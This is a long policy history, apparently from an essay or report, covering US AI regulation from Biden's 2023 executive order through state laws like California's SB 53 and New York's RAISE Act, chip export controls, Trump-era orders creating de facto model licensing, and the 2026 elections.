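The weakened parts of Alstott's plan went further than the legal powers the order relied on. He wanted developers to secure their models, but the Defense Production Act let officials demand information about security. He wanted cloud companies to check everyone who ran a very large computation, but the emergency powers behind the cloud rules concerned foreign threats. He wanted every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, but the order used the government's power to set conditions on its own research grants.

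Buchanan confirmed that the law was a constraint. He told the Washington AI Network that the government had no authority to make companies disclose their training data to the public or to require more secure AI systems. He called what the government could compel "ultimately a congressional question". He thought the administration was using its powers to the fullest.

Buchanan also said that the administration did not want to limit AI's potential unduly, so it might have rejected a power to hold models back even if a law had allowed one. The Defense Production Act had been available for decades before anyone used it this way. Somebody had to think of applying it to AI training, decide what companies should report and choose a threshold, and prepared experts were most useful for these tasks.

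### Promises the companies had already made

The reporting duty was also fairly easy for companies to accept. Fifteen of them had already made voluntary commitments at the White House, and the order turned part of those commitments into a legal duty. The first seven had agreed in July to test whether their models could help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, use tools and control physical systems, or copy themselves. The order's temporary list of test results to report contains almost the same four items in the same sequence.

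The companies had also promised to test for bias and discrimination, but the order's temporary list does not include this item. The binding duty therefore covered the dangers that most concerned safety advocates and left out the one that most concerned AI ethics groups. Legal authority may explain the difference, because a law about national defence is a more natural basis for asking about biological weapons than about biased hiring.

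The largest developers put up little resistance to the duty, at least in public, because they had already agreed to the voluntary commitments. But their consent does not explain all of section 4, since the commitments set no compute threshold and did not require anyone to report a computing cluster. The commitments also let companies decide how much to publish, whereas Buchanan said the order gave the government much more detailed test results before release.

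### Officials who already agreed

RAND may not have needed to do much persuading. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET while working in the White House and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. As the article notes, donors often support people who already agree with them, so the connection does not show that anyone dictated policy.

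Biden was interested too. Fortune (2023) reported that he discussed AI at two cabinet meetings before the order, and that his science advisers devoted two meetings to it. On the Thursday before he signed, a meeting to finish the text was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine and during the Israel–Hamas war. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Buchanan recalled that the president had been unable to tell that a video of himself was fake.

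Other people influenced the order independently of RAND. Barack Obama helped with it, and Reed called Kelly a "driving force" behind it, according to The Washington Times (2024). Kelly's background was in consumer finance, which may help explain why the order covers lenders and landlords at such length.

If officials already wanted to oversee powerful models, RAND deserves less credit for that decision and more for the details. But the safety network may have helped shape the officials' views, since Open Philanthropy had funded CSET, where both Matheny and Buchanan had worked. Having sympathetic and knowledgeable officials in place was a form of preparation for the network, even though none of them had a draft of the reporting duty in 2021. AI ethics groups had prepared in the same way when Nelson's team wrote the Blueprint from inside the White House.

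### The same ideas in Congress

Many of the same people also took the same ideas to Congress. RAND's staff presented their proposals to congressional aides and senators before Biden signed the order. Obama met Chuck Schumer and other congressional leaders to discuss how to regulate AI, Good Morning America reported.

Schumer began by educating senators. He and three colleagues, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners discussed subjects including innovation, jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, catastrophic risk and national security. The forums gave every coalition a hearing, but they also meant that the Senate was still collecting ideas when Biden signed his order.

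The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. Their most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. The figure came from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so here too politicians took a number from a text that a coalition had already written. On regulation, the senators mostly asked Senate committees to consider writing bills. The roadmap contained no bill, and Congress ended its term in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law.

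AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process dominated by industry. The delay suited companies that preferred voluntary promises, but that does not show that Schumer intended it. He may have thought a slow, bipartisan process was his only chance of passing legislation in a divided Congress.

The forums also show that access could achieve little without a majority. The safety network had fellows in three of the four offices that wrote the roadmap, and OpenAI, Microsoft and two other senators publicly backed licensing, but the roadmap did not propose a licence. At the White House, RAND's staff could help turn a proposal into a legal duty within months if an existing law supported it. The independent assessments and the power to hold back a model needed a new law, which required votes that skilled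 drafting could not supply.

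## Whose gains in Washington lasted?

Most of what the coalitions won from the federal government in 2023 had disappeared or changed by late 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty sought by safety advocates and much of the civil-rights work sought by AI ethics groups. The chip controls remained, but Trump used them as a bargaining tool. Safety advocates did better in California and New York, which passed disclosure laws for the largest developers. The developers avoided new federal legislation but never got the preemption of state law that many of them wanted. In June 2026, they found that in practice they needed the administration's approval to release their best models.

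### The revocation

Biden's reporting duty never became a permanent rule. The Commerce Department proposed detailed requirements for cloud companies in January 2024 and for developers of powerful models that September. It finalized neither before Biden left office, so Trump could end the duty by signing an order.

By late April 2024, agencies reported finishing every task the order required within 180 days, according to a White House announcement reprinted on the same page as Rubin's *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. But much of this work was guidance, which a new administration can withdraw almost as easily as an order. The government did keep the idea of a framework for screening synthetic DNA, since Trump told his science office in May 2025 to revise or replace the existing one.

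The AI Safety Institute also survived, under another name. The Commerce Department had created it in November 2023, and the following August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Congress never passed a law to establish it. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national-security risks and American competitiveness. Companies could still volunteer their models for testing, so safety advocates kept some of the institute's work but lost the wider policy it had been part of.

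### California and New York

California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious attempt to turn the 2023 safety proposals into law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

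Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous. This was close to IBM's argument for regulating uses. But exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold. He could evidently accept a compute threshold if it came with lighter duties.

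The veto also helped shape SB 53. Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his new bill along those lines, and Anthropic endorsed it.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and she signed it on 19 December. Rubin reports that the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, said it went beyond SB 53 "in significant ways", and the clearest differences are the new office and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

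| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted version published | Large developers must publish and follow one | Large developers must publish one |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
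| Licence | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | For the most serious violations, 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, ten times the maximum for a first violation under either of the later laws.

The state laws mostly adopted one of the three building blocks that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, visibility for regulators. California and New York can punish a company for hiding an incident or lying about its safety plan, but neither state's law lets officials stop a release because the plan is poor. Less than a year after Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing, even SB 1047, the leading state bill, did not include it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes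 effect in January 2027.

### What happened to civil-rights protections

AI ethics groups lost more at the federal level because they had gained more there. Under Biden's order, the Department of Housing and Urban Development explained how discrimination law applied to tenant screening, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) did the same for hiring. The EEOC removed its AI guidance within days of Trump's inauguration. Discrimination by software remained illegal, but employers had less official advice on how the law applied.

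A second change probably mattered more. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. Bias in software is often unintended, as it was in the healthcare algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

The safeguards for the government's own AI partly survived. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to adopt them by that December or, with some exceptions, stop using the AI. Travellers, for example, had to be able to refuse facial recognition at airports without losing their place in line. For "high-impact" uses, the Trump administration's April 2025 replacement still required testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. It dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination and to offer an opt-out. The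 ethics coalition thus kept the provisions that any cautious administrator might want but lost those most closely connected with discrimination.

Some states preserved or extended the rest. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it. Colorado passed the broadest law in May 2024, covering decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other important services, but legislators postponed it before it took effect. Rubin lists narrower state laws about present harms, including rules on chatbots and mental health in Utah, Illinois and Nevada, and a South Dakota ban on deepfakes in political advertisements close to an election. These protections depend on where a person lives, which the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was meant to avoid.

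### Chip controls after January 2025

The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 remained in force under Trump, making them the longest-lasting major federal AI policies. But the Commerce Department used its powers to change its own rules and to decide individual licences.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Rescinds Biden's worldwide framework for chip exports | Looser for many other countries |
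| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government | Much looser |
| January 2026 | Replaces near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Writes the December decision into the rules |

The H200's processing score is roughly 15,800, about the same as the H100's. Officials had spent two years closing gaps of a few hundred points, but this score is more than three times the limit of 4,800 set in 2022 and nearly seven times the H20's score.

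Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the July reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick. Others suspected that Trump wanted something from Beijing before trade talks. Lutnick then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials responded by telling companies not to buy the H20, so the concession brought Nvidia much less business than it had expected.

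Phenomenal World argues that the controls had already failed, citing DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that was competitive with American ones. It reasons that DeepSeek either managed without American chips or got them despite the ban. But DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. If that is true, DeepSeek's success is better evidence of a loophole in the first rule than of a failure of controls in general.

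The journalist Sebastian Mallaby also argued that the controls had failed, and he wanted Washington to negotiate an AI safety agreement with Beijing instead, according to The Wire China. Whether or not the controls slowed China, they lasted only in part. The national-security coalition kept its legal framework but lost control of how it was used. Biden officials used the rules to deny China computing power, while the Trump administration could also use them to raise revenue and gain leverage in trade talks.

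The administration also wanted to sell more American AI to other countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil complained that its export programme risked approving deals that companies would have made anyway (*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, 2026). Raimondo's side had largely won the old dispute over the Gulf, though the administration was less cautious than she had been.

### The June 2026 order

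In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The announcement made Washington more interested in safety, which several years of warnings had failed to do. Just Security reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", the same comparison that supporters of licensing had used in 2023.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The main change was to cut the government's time for examining a model before release from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order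 Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

The order invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. It also provided for a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about software flaws and, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), for secret tests run by the National Security Agency. All participation was voluntary, and the order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

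Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. They returned on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

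Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this licensing in practice. He made the case in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and returned to it in Lawfare, a national-security publication. He argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but that after Anthropic's experience no company could treat a government request as optional. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the limits on GPT-5.6 answered the question of whether officials had singled Anthropic out. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion as Conner about licensing.

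They are right about the effect, at least for the summer of 2026. A company that wanted to sell a finished model waited until officials agreed. But this system lacked nearly everything that made the 2023 proposals defensible. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body with rules against conflicts of interest, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards that developers could read in advance. In August, the administration finished a framework for testing models and kept it secret. Outsiders could not even tell which models it covered, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", the worst version of licensing.

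Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, but he worries about who held the power. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the terms of the military's use of its models, and had tried to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without published standards or a clear right of appeal, nobody outside the government could easily tell a safety decision from retaliation.

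The legal basis was weak too. Just Security noted that the June order cited no law that could support a permit system, and predicted that courts would quickly block one. Commerce relied instead on export law, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export law fits poorly here, partly because a model's future answers do not exist yet. An export category for model weights would have provided a clearer basis. Biden's worldwide framework would have created one, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it a year earlier.

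Safety advocates might claim some credit for the return of an idea they had promoted. One commentary, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, described the June order as a fairly major win for people in the administration who cared about safety, though its author opposed the order. But there is no public evidence that those officials worked from the 2023 proposals. The agencies involved worked on national security, and Commerce used the same power it had been using on chips since 2022.

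### The campaign for preemption

After 2024, the developers' main request was federal preemption. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

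Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed federal officials to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court and to withhold some funding from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later anyway. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to block one.

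Early in the year, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) explained why Congress was unlikely to help. Democrats expected a better deal after the November elections, and meanwhile they could campaign against the technology companies. Leicht was right that Congress would do nothing before the elections. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combined federal rules for advanced models with preemption. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that many Democrats considered that combination unacceptable.

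By then the developers' public position had shifted again. Baird (2026) noted in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown and for regulation. Some in the industry had already begun in June to miss Biden's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's order had asked developers for reports under published terms. The developers had helped to end that system, and the one that replaced it had no published terms.

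### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Companies and investors also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, wanted a single national AI policy and light regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Anthropic had signed the same White House commitments as OpenAI in 2023, but it gave $40 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backed candidates who favoured binding safety rules.

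Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending by AI-focused groups at $72.3 million by 6 November. Industry groups spent $27.9 million, while safety groups and a newer set of populist groups together spent $44.4 million. The populists, whose supporters included teachers' unions, wanted to make AI companies' money a political liability. Their complaint about who controls AI resembles AI Now's from 2023, but Gage found that the ethics groups spent nothing on campaigns.

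The primaries went well for the industry. In the summer, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with two still to face voters. Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed, lost in New York. The industry did much worse in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says Leading the Future entered one competitive race, in South Carolina, and lost it. Gage counts three competitive races, all of which it lost.

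It is tempting to read this as a verdict on AI policy, but party explains the results better. Gage names 13 candidates whom one of the two main networks supported in notable races:

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

Every Democrat on the list won, and all but one of the Republicans lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Public First did better mostly because more of its listed candidates were Democrats, including Wiener, who had written SB 1047 and SB 53.

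Observers disagree about how much AI affected the vote. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. The poll doesn't separate AI from data centres, and people may feel strongly about a data centre near their home without caring how the government tests models. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

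The elections may matter more for what the new Congress does from January 2027. Hashim expects it to pass mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models within a few months. That would be a licensing law, which Congress declined to adopt in 2023 and 2024. He estimated that Democrats could have 56 senators, so they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. But any bill must also survive Trump's veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. To override it, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, even with the 261 House seats Hashim thought possible, 29 Republican representatives.

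Democrats also have not agreed on a bill. Their proposals in October ranged from a liability law to a ban on superintelligence. A bill by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would create a standards agency and an emergency switch to shut models down. Hashim's forecast is therefore optimistic. Transformer's main funder has also long supported the policies he expects to win.

### Did safety advocates ask for too much?

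Soon after Trump's election, Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had wasted much of the opportunity they had in 2023. They asked for binding rules against dangers that did not yet exist. Such rules impose burdens immediately, but nobody sees their benefits until something goes wrong. Warnings about biological weapons left some officials more alarmed than the evidence justified, and the advocates lost credibility when tests showed limited danger. Their opponents learned to work together during the fight over SB 1047. He thought the advocates should have concentrated on building and protecting AI safety institutes, which attracted little opposition and could advise governments when the dangers became clearer.

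Britain's AI safety institute outlasted a change of government and got early access to Mythos. The American institute outlasted the executive order that accompanied its creation. California's SB 53 passed after State Senator Scott Wiener dropped mandatory audits and the ban on dangerous releases, which suggests that a narrower proposal might have succeeded sooner. Even an administration hostile to regulation acted within about two months once a model with serious hacking abilities existed.

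Other events fit Leicht's argument less well. Two of the largest states regulated the same companies a year later, which should have been harder if SB 1047 had strengthened the opposition as much as Leicht feared. The vetoed bill also led to the expert report that SB 53 drew on, and may have made SB 53 look moderate. It is hard to know whether SB 1047 delayed SB 53 or helped it pass, because there is no way to test what a milder bill would have done in 2024. The American institute also did not get the leading role that Leicht's strategy implies, since the June 2026 order gave the secret tests to the National Security Agency.

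Leicht conceded that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly. In December 2024 he listed computer hacking among future threats, and about 16 months later it had become an emergency. Congress still had no law in place, which is roughly what the advocates had feared.

Mallaby's essay "The AI Trilemma", in *Foreign Affairs*, attributes the problem to American policymakers' conflicting aims. He summarises these aims in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, an episode of his podcast: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. This conflict explains the reversals since 2025 better than Leicht's theory does. Trump let Nvidia sell the H200, which helped an American company but somewhat reduced the lead over China. He withdrew the May draft because he feared it would slow American firms, then signed nearly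 the same text 12 days later, and his Commerce Department later restricted the country's best models.

The trilemma is less useful for explaining which gains survived, because a narrow focus did not reliably protect a policy. Biden's framework for chip exports dealt with a single subject and lasted four months. The state laws also had narrow aims, but they survived mainly because Trump had no power to revoke them. Biden's order tried to serve all three goals and civil rights as well, and that breadth did give opponents more to attack. Ted Cruz portrayed even its reporting duty as part of a censorship plan.

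That suggests a simpler explanation: a policy lasts if it is hard to undo. Trump cancelled an executive order in a day and a new export rule within months, but a year of effort did not remove SB 53. The AI institute and the chip controls are exceptions. No statute protected the institute, but it survived because the new administration found a use for it. Commerce could have repealed the chip controls at any time, but a rule that officials can relax for one buyer and tighten for another is more useful to a president than no rule.
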